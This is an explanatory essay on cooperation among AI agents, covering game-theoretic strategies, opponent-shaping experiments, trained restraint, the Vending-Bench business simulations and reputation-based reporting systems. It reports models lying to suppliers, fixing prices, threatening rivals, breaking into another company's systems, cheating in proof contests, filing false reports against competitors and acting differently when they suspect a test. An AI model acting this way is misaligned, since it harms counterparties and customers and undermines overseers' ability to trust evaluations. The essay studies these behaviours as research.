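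Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats its last move if it scored 5 or 3 and switches if it scored 1 or 0, so neither player has to assign blame. After A's mistake in round 2, A has scored 5 and defects again, while B has scored 0 and switches to defection. Both score 1 in round 3 and switch, so they cooperate again in round 4. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, generous tit-for-tat succeeded tit-for-tat as champion, and win-stay, lose-shift came next.

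The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it keeps giving a persistent defector another chance. A player that always defects against it scores 5 and 1 in turn, for an average of 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, the defector loses nothing in a match without end and comes out slightly ahead in any match that might stop, because the 5 comes first. If mutual defection scored less than 1, the strategy would deter persistent defection. An engineer using one of these strategies therefore needs to know the payoffs as well as the likely errors.

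### The extortion objection

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player who remembers only the last round can fix a relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses this to make its own gain over mutual defection, say, three times its opponent's.

With the usual payoffs, it can do so by cooperating with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only its opponent defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and never after both defected. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.73 and the opponent 1.91. The extortioner's gain over 1 is then 2.73, three times the opponent's gain of 0.91.

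The opponent can't score more than 1.91. Whenever its score rises, the extortioner's rises three times as much, so an opponent that adjusts its play to raise its score will drift towards full cooperation and stay there. As *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* explains, an extortioner never scores less than its opponent, and tit-for-tat is the special case in which the ratio is one to one. This complicates the view that repeated contact favours fairness, since an agent may score higher by reciprocating on unequal terms.

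One reply is that extortion does badly once it is common. Two extortioners can't each gain three times as much as the other unless both gain nothing, so each ends up with 1, which is also all an extortioner gets against strict tit-for-tat. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that extortionate strategies are powerful in a single match but unstable in evolving populations.

Another reply is that the victim can refuse to give in. This lowers its own score by 0.3 points per round and the extortioner's by 0.9. An extortioner that learns from its scores may then offer better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

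Refusal works only if the victim is willing to accept a lower payoff, and people may not be when they know they face a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against generous or extortionate computer programs. When play went on long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate programs scored higher than the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged above the payoff for mutual cooperation. People may resist an unfair person out of anger but be more inclined to adapt to an unfair program. If so, an agent that deals repeatedly with people can gain from extortion.

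### Do learning agents find reciprocity?

Axelrod's programs came from people who had thought about the game, but a learning agent has to discover reciprocity by trial and error. Early experiments suggested that such agents often fail to.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simple video game called Gathering. Two agents moved around a grid and earned a point for each apple they picked up. Each could also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappeared from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earned no points, so the only reason for an agent to do it was to keep the apples for itself. The paper calls such games sequential social dilemmas because agents cooperate or defect through a series of actions rather than a single move.

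They varied how quickly apples grew back in Gathering and how long a hit removed the rival, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often the agents fired. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to attack when apples were scarce. They also attacked more when a hit removed the rival for longer, because this made the first successful attack more valuable. In the hawk–dove game, by contrast, worse injuries discourage fighting because every attacker risks one.

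More patient agents were also more aggressive, the opposite of what one would expect from Axelrod's argument. An attack in Gathering takes time at first and brings a benefit only later, when the attacker has the apples to itself, so an agent has to value future rewards to attack. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, apparently because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves got a larger reward by catching prey together, larger networks led to more cooperation. The effect of a larger network therefore depended on whether fighting or cooperating took more skill.

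These results are good evidence that aggression can arise without anyone rewarding it, but weaker evidence against reciprocity, because the networks received only the current view of the grid and had no memory of who had fired first. Each agent also treated its rival as part of the environment and had no way to represent that the rival was learning too.

### Learning that takes the rival's learning into account

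In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA, a learning method in which an agent takes into account its own effect on what its opponent learns.

In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, five probabilities describe an agent's whole policy: how likely it is to cooperate in the first round, and how likely after each of the four possible outcomes of the round before. An ordinary or "naive" learner works out which small change to these probabilities would raise its own return if the opponent stayed the same, and makes that change. A LOLA agent, A, goes further:

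1. It starts from its own policy and its opponent B's.
2. It predicts the small change that B, as a naive learner, will make next.
3. It works out how that change would differ if A's own policy were slightly different.
4. It adjusts its policy to raise the return it will get after B has changed.

A and B have policies θ₁ and θ₂ and expected returns V₁ and V₂. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is B's next learning step. That step follows the slope of V₂, which depends on θ₁, so A can influence it. LOLA therefore adds to the naive update a term that multiplies how much A gains when B's policy shifts by how much A's policy alters the direction of that shift.

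This extra term favours reciprocity. B learns to cooperate, which benefits A, if A cooperates only after B has done so, but B learns to defect if A cooperates whatever happens.

Across 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of LOLA agents as playing tit-for-tat, compared with 21% of naive learners. On a scale where −1 is constant mutual cooperation and −2 is constant mutual defection, LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and naive pairs −1.98. These scores are more informative than the classifications, since naive pairs did almost no better than constant defection even though a fifth of naive learners counted as tit-for-tat.

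A LOLA agent also outscored a naive one, −1.28 to −1.54, so an agent had reason to adopt LOLA whichever method its opponent used. An agent that looked one step further ahead to exploit a LOLA opponent gained no benefit.

The original method needed a lot of information, including the opponent's exact policy. In a harder game where agents collected coloured coins and harmed each other by taking the other's colour, LOLA agents with that information took their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the opponent's policy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% for agents that took coins indiscriminately. The need for this information was a serious limit, because rival companies are unlikely to show each other their agents' internal parameters.

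Later researchers reduced the approach's need for inside information, and their work also showed how easily it can be used for exploitation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied it to two copies of a small language model from Google. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, saw a running tally of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for steering what the naive learner learned.

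Two naive learners settled on mutual defection and got 1 each. When a shaper played, it averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. This is worse for the opponent than Press and Dyson's extortion, under which giving in at least beats mutual defection. The shaper began by cooperating often, then cut back to a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally reduced its cooperation gradually. In the game of chicken, shapers learned early to press ahead, and their opponents learned to swerve.

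The technique can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. Nine in ten naive pairs ended up hunting hares, while pairs with a shaper reliably hunted stag and scored 3.96 each, up from 1.30. The result depends on what the shaper is rewarded for. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave it an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, its opponent's score rose from 1 to 2.86.

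The victims in this experiment changed their internal parameters between episodes, while most deployed models stay fixed during a task, so the danger is greatest for agents whose developers keep training them on records of their interactions with other agents. The experiment also used only one small model, which chose each move by producing a single token. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be harder to exploit or better at exploiting others.

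### Varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a simpler way to train agents to cooperate. Their agents were sequence models, the same broad kind of system as language models, and could adapt to an opponent during a match by reading the record of earlier rounds. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against simple players with randomly chosen habits, without being told which kind it faced. Under two training algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate with each other in matches of 100 rounds.

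Weis and colleagues then examined the steps of this process separately. Agents trained against the random players learned to identify an opponent's habits within a match and play the best reply. This made them easy to extort, and new agents trained against a frozen copy of one learned to do so. But when the researchers trained two extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative. Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners would have been stuck at a payoff of 1 each, but these agents could adapt, so each pushed the other towards cooperation.

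The variety of training opponents was essential. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that were told at the start of each match whom they were facing. The second failure is surprising, because lasting names ought to help agents build trust. Weis and colleagues attribute it to the fact that these agents had no need to work out an opponent's strategy from its behaviour, and an agent without that skill gives its opponent nothing to shape. Names may still help agents that already adapt to one another. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale to language models, which also train on varied material and adapt to what they read, but they tested it only on small networks in the prisoner's dilemma.

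Lee and colleagues went back to explicit shaping but used a program to find the learning rule. Once deployed, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience. Against a naive learner, the agent ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds while its opponent cooperated in 93%. When the agent played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 93% of rounds overall and in nearly all rounds by the end.

The agent's record of exploiting naive opponents and cooperating with its equals is limited evidence that sophisticated agents will keep the peace. During the part of training in which the agent played itself, Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their two scores. That removes most of the conflict between them, so the cooperation was not purely self-interested. In the game of chicken, the agent also refused to yield to agents trained with two other shaping methods. Those agents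 drove straight on too, and most of the rounds ended in a crash.

### Copies that defect together

Many real agents will share a model, which changes how reciprocity works. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their overall rewards. Anthropic describes this in one sentence, without giving figures or saying whether the agents knew when the game would end. If they did know, each probably planned to defect just before the end, and because they were near-copies, they picked the same moment.

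For identical agents, the temptation to defect is largely an illusion. An agent gets 5 only if it defects while its opponent cooperates. If both are sure to make the same move, each gets 3 for cooperating or 1 for defecting, so they would do better to cooperate even in the last round. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, since its choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Anthropic's agents evidently didn't, or at least didn't act on it. They failed to cooperate even though they were alike and could talk to each other.

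Reciprocity, the usual remedy, also fails when both parties defect at once, because it relies on one party cooperating while the other defects, so that there is a cooperative move to copy. Two strict tit-for-tat players that defect together will copy each other's defection for the rest of the match. Two win-stay, lose-shift players would each score 1, switch, and cooperate again in the next round.

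## The view that restraint must be trained into each agent

Reciprocity works only between agents that meet again and recognise each other. A company's buying agent might deal with a supplier's agent just once, by email, and either could change its name the next day. They have no shared history to consult or future relationship to protect, and there may be nobody to complain to. If one of them passes up a chance to cheat, the reason has to lie in the agent itself.

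Those who would train restraint into agents expect many agents to meet in places that no single operator controls, and to act too fast for a person to step in. A trained disposition stays with the agent in all of these places. It applies in the first round of a repeated interaction, when there is no earlier behaviour to copy, and in the last, when retaliation is no longer a threat. A handful of developers train the models behind a huge number of agents, so any change in training, including a mistake, reaches every copy of a model.

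### One property at a time

A developer who wants to train restraint has to know which dispositions produce it and how to tell whether an agent has them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which doubts that more rounds of the prisoner's dilemma will help, proposes breaking cooperative behaviour into separate properties. Some researchers would study how a property affects outcomes when agents interact. For example, agents that consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way manage shared resources more sustainably. Other researchers would measure how strongly a particular agent has the property.

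The foundation's list came out of a workshop in 2025 and has 27 entries. Some, such as skill at deception and at making threats, are not virtues. Studying one property at a time lets a researcher test it with many small, unrelated tasks. If an agent keeps its promises in scheduling, bookkeeping and bargaining, the wording of any one task is unlikely to be the reason. Some small tasks can also pass for ordinary work, which makes it harder for the agent to recognise a test.

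Five of the properties are directly relevant to restraint. One is the ability to model others, or to work out what another agent wants and how it will respond. An agent that can't think of an innocent reason for a deleted file will treat the deletion as an attack. But more of this ability isn't always safer, because it also helps an agent exploit others, as the opponent-shaping experiments showed.

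An agent also makes assumptions about strangers. It may cheat first if it expects them to cheat, and it is easy to exploit if it expects them to be honest.

The foundation defines trustworthiness as keeping commitments even when doing so is against the agent's interests, and not making commitments it may be unable to keep. A useful test has to give the agent a reason to break a promise. Suppose an agent has promised a rival the server from noon, and at noon its own job needs ten more minutes. Whether it hands over the server is better evidence of trustworthiness than any number of promises it had no reason to break.

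Recognising norms is harder than following written rules because many norms are unwritten. A newcomer to a codebase might have to infer from past changes that nobody approves their own work. The foundation treats complying with norms as a separate property from recognising them. It suggests distinguishing agents that comply to avoid the consequences of a breach from agents that comply regardless, although both kinds behave alike as long as a breach has consequences.

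The last of the five is willingness to sanction others for breaking a norm, as the policing macaques did when they broke up fights between others. A group may be unable to keep its norms if no member does this. But an agent that is quick to punish and bad at recognising norms will start fights with agents that have done nothing wrong.

For each property, the foundation separates what an agent can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity). An agent too clumsy to deceive anyone and an agent that could deceive but doesn't will both tell few successful lies, but only the second is showing restraint. The first may start deceiving people after its next upgrade. The foundation adds that the propensities of current models come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, so they are weak evidence of how future agents trained for other purposes will behave.

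The approach depends on listing the right properties. If researchers leave out or misdefine an important one, agents with good scores could still fight. The foundation would therefore keep using simulations to check whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted. It hasn't yet reported any such predictions.

### Rewards that count the other side

The most direct way to give a learning agent a disposition is to change its reward. A prosocial reward adds a share, s, of the other agent's payoff to the agent's own. In the server queue, an agent that keeps a steady pace alongside a steady rival scores 3 + 3s. If it floods instead, it scores 5, because the rival gets nothing, so a steady pace is better when s is above 2/3. Against a rival that floods, the agent scores 5s by staying steady and 1 + s by flooding, so a steady pace is better when s is above 1/4.

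A moderate amount of concern for others therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. With s at 1/2, the agent does best by flooding if its rival stays steady and by staying steady if its rival floods. With s above 2/3, the agent stays steady whatever its rival does. Two such agents get 3 each, but a selfish rival can flood the queue every round, taking 5 and leaving the agent's principal with nothing.

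The choice of whose payoffs to include in the reward also matters. If two pricing agents value each other's profits but not their customers' money, they have a reason to keep prices high. A similar problem arises when developers train agents to work together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses a group of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in 2026. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to one another. In its reasoning, one agent cited its peers' attacks as a reason to continue.

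Another approach is to reward equality. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If x is a person's own payoff and y the other person's, the value of an outcome is

x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much the person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Suppose a designer uses this formula as the reward in the server queue and sets both at 1/2. Flooding against a steady rival is now worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 for a steady pace. Against a rival that floods, a steady pace is worth −2.5 and flooding is worth 1. The agent therefore keeps a steady pace with a steady rival and floods against one that floods, so a selfish rival can't exploit it for long.

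The weakness is that mutual flooding is still an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what the agents assume about each other. If an agent thinks a stranger will keep a steady pace with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p − 2.5(1 − p) from doing the same and 2.5p + (1 − p) from flooding. A steady pace is better only if p is above 7/8, so an agent that is 80% sure the stranger will keep one will still flood.

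An agent that dislikes being behind can also gain from sabotage. Suppose it has 4, its rival has 10, and its reward is what it has minus half the gap, or 4 − 3 = 1. If it spends 1 to destroy 4 of the rival's, they have 3 and 6, and its reward is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The agent's reward has gone up even though both agents have less.

In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind trained groups of agents in simple video games, lowering an agent's reward when it was ahead of or behind the others. Agents penalised for being ahead did more of the unrewarded work of cleaning a shared river, and agents penalised for being behind punished others for picking too many apples. Both dispositions helped these groups. The designer of a game can calculate such rewards because they know every agent's payoff, but outside a game an agent can only guess what a rival has gained or lost.

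### Written principles and hostile partners

Developers of language models can also describe the conduct they want in words. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards a document, called a constitution, that sets out the values and behaviour it intends. In a common version of this approach, a model responds to many prompts, a second model grades the responses against the written principles, and training makes highly graded responses more likely. Written principles can apply to situations that no formula covers. The risk is that the model learns to get high grades rather than to follow the principles, and only in the kinds of case that are graded.

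Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives a reason to take this risk seriously. In about 1,000 artificial conversations, Mythos 5 scored best or tied for best on all 15 measures of adherence to the constitution. The conversations covered seven themes, including honesty and avoiding harm, but not dealings with rival agents. In a business simulation with rivals, the same model proposed fixing prices.

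Developers can prepare an agent for rivals by training it against hostile partners, such as simulated swindlers and ruthless competitors, and rewarding it for doing well despite them. The aim is to teach the agent to defend itself by refusing bad deals. But if the reward depends only on results, the agent gets the same reward for defeating a swindler with a lie as for refusing the deal. It may also come to assume that most strangers are enemies. Anderson argues that adding a grader to look for misconduct won't solve this, because as long as misconduct brings high rewards, the training favours misconduct that the grader can't detect.

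### The vending-machine case

The best-documented example comes from Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs. According to TechFeed, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers and dealing with customers. Its score is its final bank balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

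Anderson writes that when Anthropic introduced training to resist adversarial agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the Arena. He says these behaviours disappeared once Anthropic left the training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) makes a narrower claim. It says that the training of the previous model, Opus 4.7, had focused on "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents", and that Anthropic removed this training after finding that it had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

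So the training had two aims, and Anthropic doesn't say which caused the dishonesty. Its account is also about the single-business version of the test, not the Arena. Anthropic doesn't explain how it traced the dishonesty to this training, and the two models may differ in other ways. The misconduct also predates Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists Opus 4.6 among the models that had formed cartels and lied about refunds, and Anthropic doesn't say whether that model had the same training.

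Some misconduct persisted in Opus 4.8, so "disappeared" is also too strong. Andon Labs found no lies about refunds and no attempts to control a competitor through its supplies, but the model still fixed prices, less often than its predecessors did. In one run it joined a price-fixing agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened other agents with a price war if they broke such agreements.

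Some of the behaviour that had disappeared returned in Fable 5, released in June. It planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices, and it lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer. Against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only model to initiate price-fixing. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but Anthropic reports that even after adjusting for this, it colluded at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate. Anthropic does not explain why the behaviour returned.

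The next model, Claude Opus 5, invented bids from suppliers and ignored requests for refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Vending Times reported that it broke 11 agreements with other agents in the Arena, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

The instructions in these tests strongly discourage restraint. Andon Labs told the agents that competed against Fable 5 to maximize their profits relative to their competitors', and that only the most profitable would still be operating after the year. An agent in this position is much like an animal that fights only one battle in its life. A model that cheats in these tests might behave better under milder instructions, but some businesses will give their agents instructions like these.

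The case is good evidence that training affects how agents treat one another, since Anthropic traced part of the dishonesty to particular training and the next model was more honest. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to train restraint deliberately, because Anthropic had wanted a competent and robust negotiator and discovered the side effect afterwards.

### The cost of holding back alone

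Critics of trained restraint object that an agent that holds back when others don't will be exploited. Opus 4.8's results seem to support them. Andon Labs found that it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

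It was also somewhat easier to hijack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Anthropic says its safeguards close the gap in practice. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* suggests that removing the adversarial training may have been responsible. If restrained agents lose money, businesses will buy others, much as hawks spread through a population of doves.

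Being cheated isn't a form of restraint, however. An agent that refuses to pay a swindler harms nobody, so a developer could in principle teach it to spot fraud and walk away without teaching it to lie. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists exploitability as a separate property from altruism and trustworthiness, though it notes that many of the properties overlap. Some of Opus 4.8's losses had little to do with good conduct. It often left its machine nearly empty and charged far more than its competitors for a Coke. Andon Labs suspects it also forgot things, because at its highest setting it produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

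Results from other developers' models suggest that cheating isn't needed to win. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 and didn't initiate any price-fixing in its contest with Fable 5. In another round, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, more than any other agent, but finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to TechFeed. However, Sol also proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and a $400 gap in one round is weak evidence.

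Nobody has yet shown a training method that reliably gives an agent the defences without the aggression. Anthropic said in May that it was working on one. Until such a method exists, the objection remains a practical concern, even if it is wrong in principle.

### When the agent suspects a test

A disposition towards restraint is of little use if it depends on how a situation is described. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then did it anyway and described it as market stabilisation. It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to join a cartel, but Andon Labs thinks it feared the consequences, since its reasoning dwelt on penalties the simulation might contain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on the basis that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.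 A model's written reasoning isn't proof of its motives, but an agent that behaves well only because it might be penalised lacks the disposition this view calls for.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to tell records of real use from artificial copies, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because someone is grading it, or worse because nobody can get hurt, so its score could be too high or too low.

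Defenders of trained restraint can point to evidence that dispositions are becoming steadier. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 behaves more consistently than less capable Claude models when the prompt changes but the situation stays the same. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, behaviour changed only modestly. Opus 4.8 also had more trouble telling tests from real use when the tests were built from records of real programming sessions, which suggests that the foundation's plan for tests that look like ordinary work is feasible. Even Fable 5 kept some limits in the simulation, refusing to commit insurance fraud under pressure.

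Most of this evidence comes from tests without competing agents, so it may not apply to agents under pressure from rivals. An agent could also make the opposite mistake, taking a real market for a simulation and cheating real customers because it believes they don't exist. Better tests won't remove this danger, and more realistic ones may increase it, because they leave the agent with fewer ways to tell when people can be hurt.

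## The view that restraint needs rules and penalties

Honest agents may start cheating when their competitors cheat. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a DeepMind study in which agents competed to prove mathematical statements. Some found they could make a proof trivial by redefining the problem's notation. Others kept attempting real proofs until the cheats had repeatedly beaten them with a fraction of the effort, and then began to cheat too. One agent, prover-beta, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving until integrity was restored.

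Prover-beta had the right disposition, but nobody would act on its complaints. Advocates of enforcement think restraint lasts only where somebody detects breaches and penalizes them. Even an agent that cares only about winning will then hold back if it would lose more by cheating than it would gain, and an agent that would rather be honest can be honest without putting itself at a disadvantage.

### How people govern what they share

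The case for enforcement draws on long experience with fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, whose users face much the same dilemma as the agents in the server queue. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom says she looked for the specific rules that made some of these systems succeed, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. Her team had recorded 27 rules about who may use a resource and 112 about how users may harvest it.

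The systems that lasted did share some broader features, which Ostrom called design principles:

- clear boundaries around the resource and around the group entitled to use it
- rules that suit local conditions and divide costs in proportion to benefits
- a say in the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitoring of the users and the resource, by people who are users themselves or answer to them
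- graduated sanctions, which start very low and get stronger if a user repeatedly breaks a rule
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that accepts the users' right to make their own rules
- several layers of organisation where the resource is part of a larger system.

A later review covered more than 100 studies of these principles. In two-thirds of them, robust systems followed most of the principles and failed systems didn't. Monitoring has particularly good support. Among 178 groups of forest users, those that monitored more tended to have denser forests, whether or not the group had a formal organisation or depended heavily on the forest. This is a correlation, and people may also guard a forest more closely because it is in good condition.

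### How large a penalty has to be

In the server queue, an agent that floods against a steady rival gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose the operator catches one flood in four and imposes a penalty S for each one it catches. The average penalty per flood is then S/4, so flooding leaves the agent worse off once S is above 8. In general, a penalty deters an agent only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection. *Institutional AI* uses the same condition for firms that collude, where the gain is the extra profit from colluding.

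With a penalty of 9, flooding against a steady rival brings 5 − 2.25 = 2.75 on average, less than the 3 for a steady pace. Against a rival that floods, it brings 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, less than the 0 for a steady pace. The penalty therefore removes the dilemma, because an agent does better by keeping a steady pace whatever its rival does.

A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection, and vice versa, up to a point. An operator that catches half of all floods needs a penalty of 4 to deter them, while one that catches one in sixteen needs 32. But an operator can't take more than the offender has, so no fine will deter an agent with only 5 to lose unless the operator catches at least two floods in five.

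An enforcer that often punishes innocent agents can cancel all the gains from restraint. Suppose the operator also wrongly penalises a steady agent one time in eight. Flooding now yields 5 − S/4 and a steady pace yields 3 − S/8, so the penalty S must be above 16 to deter flooding. At that level, two steady agents get about 1 each, the same as if they had flooded each other.

Graduated sanctions start with a very low penalty and increase it for repeated breaches. The first penalty won't deter a single deliberate breach, but it does little harm if the breach was an accident or the accusation was wrong. It can still deter an agent that expects to be around for the heavier penalties that follow. The system depends on recognising repeat offenders, because an agent that came back under a new name each time would only ever receive the lowest penalty.

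### Who pays for punishment

Without an operator, the agents have to punish one another, which takes time or money. Suppose twenty agents share a server and one of them can spend $1 to prevent a flood that would cost each agent $0.50. The group saves $10, but the agent that pays saves only $0.50 and ends up worse off. Every agent would rather leave the job to someone else, so a group of purely self-interested agents would punish nobody.

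In experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, participants paid out of their own earnings to penalise those who had given little to a common fund. They did so even when the groups changed after every round and they had no future dealings with the offender to protect. Participants contributed more when punishment was possible.

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports similar experiments with a shared resource. Eight people each divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a common one that paid less if the group overused it. In equilibrium, the group would put a total of 64 tokens into the common investment, but it could have earned considerably more by putting in only 36. When participants could not talk to or punish each other, they put in more than 64.

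The researchers then let participants pay a fee to fine one another. Participants did this so often that their net earnings fell, although earnings before fees and fines rose. A few who had been fined seem to have taken revenge on people who had shown restraint. Groups that met face to face and chose to adopt their own sanctioning system did far better, earning 90% of the possible maximum even after subtracting their few fines.

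It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the fines, since the groups had also talked and made promises. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* separates the two in an experiment with more realistic, nonlinear payoffs. Punishment by peers didn't increase cooperation, with or without informal agreements, and agreements alone worked significantly better.

Rules imposed from outside can also restrain people less than discussion does. In a field experiment in rural Colombia that Ostrom describes, people from five villages discussed how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. In five other villages, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding it. The villagers under the rule harvested more than those who talked. Ostrom takes this as a sign that imposed rules can crowd out voluntary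 cooperation, though the low inspection rate may partly explain the result.

Robert Axelrod, who had run the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, argued in 1986 that a norm can't last unless its enforcers have a reason to enforce it. One solution he explored is a metanorm, under which members of the group also punish anyone who lets a breach pass. In the server example, an agent would gain by punishing if it would lose more than 0.5 on average by letting a breach pass. But the metanorm needs enforcing too, because someone must punish those who ignore it. A group can also leave enforcement to members who can do it easily, like the dominant male macaques that ended fights just by approaching.

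Good will may not be enough to restrain AI agents, since some models that reason at length free-ride even in games where they can punish one another. Software can make punishment nearly effortless, however, because an agent can report a rival in one line and leave the penalty to the platform. This also makes it easy for an agent to get rid of an innocent competitor by reporting it.

### When agents report their rivals

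Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what agents do with such a reporting system. They built three simulated environments, each with written norms and lasting up to 15 rounds:

- In the marketing environment, agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, prohibited deceptive claims.
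- In the chatbot environment, agents met in pairs and answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer. The norms came from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that started with 3,000 fish. Each could take up to 100 fish a round, and if the stock fell too low everyone's income ended.

Half the agents in each run were meant to follow the norms and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt trained some of the bad agents on bad medical advice and insecure code, because earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. They gave the others hostile prompts, ranging from an order to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon. The good agents got either matching training on sound advice and secure code or a friendly prompt.

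Under the simplest rule, the platform permanently removed any agent that another agent reported. As expected, the bad agents broke the norms more often. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports, and the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. The specially trained bad agents filed false reports even though their training didn't involve reporting, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor.

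In the fishery, most reports by the specially trained agents were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A fishing agent that takes too much harms the stock that all the others live on, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the true culprit. Marketing agents compete for the same votes, so they benefit from removing any rival, whether or not it has broken a rule. The fishing agents could also see each other's catches, which may have helped. However, agents ordered to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

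An obvious fix is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model for this, since a large one would cost too much at scale. Its input was the accused agent's recent actions and the reason stated in the report. This helped, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another. They next tried removing any agent whose report failed, a rule they call Backfire. This also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or whose accurate report the checker had wrongly rejected.

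Their better solution keeps a record of how reliable each agent's reports have been:

1. Every agent starts with a reliability of 2/3.
2. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to the accused agent's suspicion score.
3. Once that score reaches 2/3, the small model checks the accused agent and the platform removes it if the model finds a clear violation.
4. The platform then updates the reliability of everyone whose report contributed, and sets the suspicion score back to zero.

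In the basic version, called RepVote, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has a reliability of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A newcomer's report is enough by itself to start a check. After one false report, the newcomer's reliability falls to 1/2, and its next report counts only if someone else reports the same agent. The weakness is that an agent can offset false reports with accurate ones. If it files two accurate reports for every false one, its reliability stays at 2/3 indefinitely.

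The final version, EscRepVote, makes each false report weigh more than the one before. The first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. A single false report now lowers a newcomer's reliability from 2/3 to 1/3. The agent then needs 6 accurate reports to return to 2/3, or 18 after two false reports and 36 after three. Out of 100 reports, an agent could make 33 false ones under RepVote without ending below its starting reliability, but only 5 under EscRepVote. A false report never removes the agent that made it, so an agent can still survive an honest mistake.

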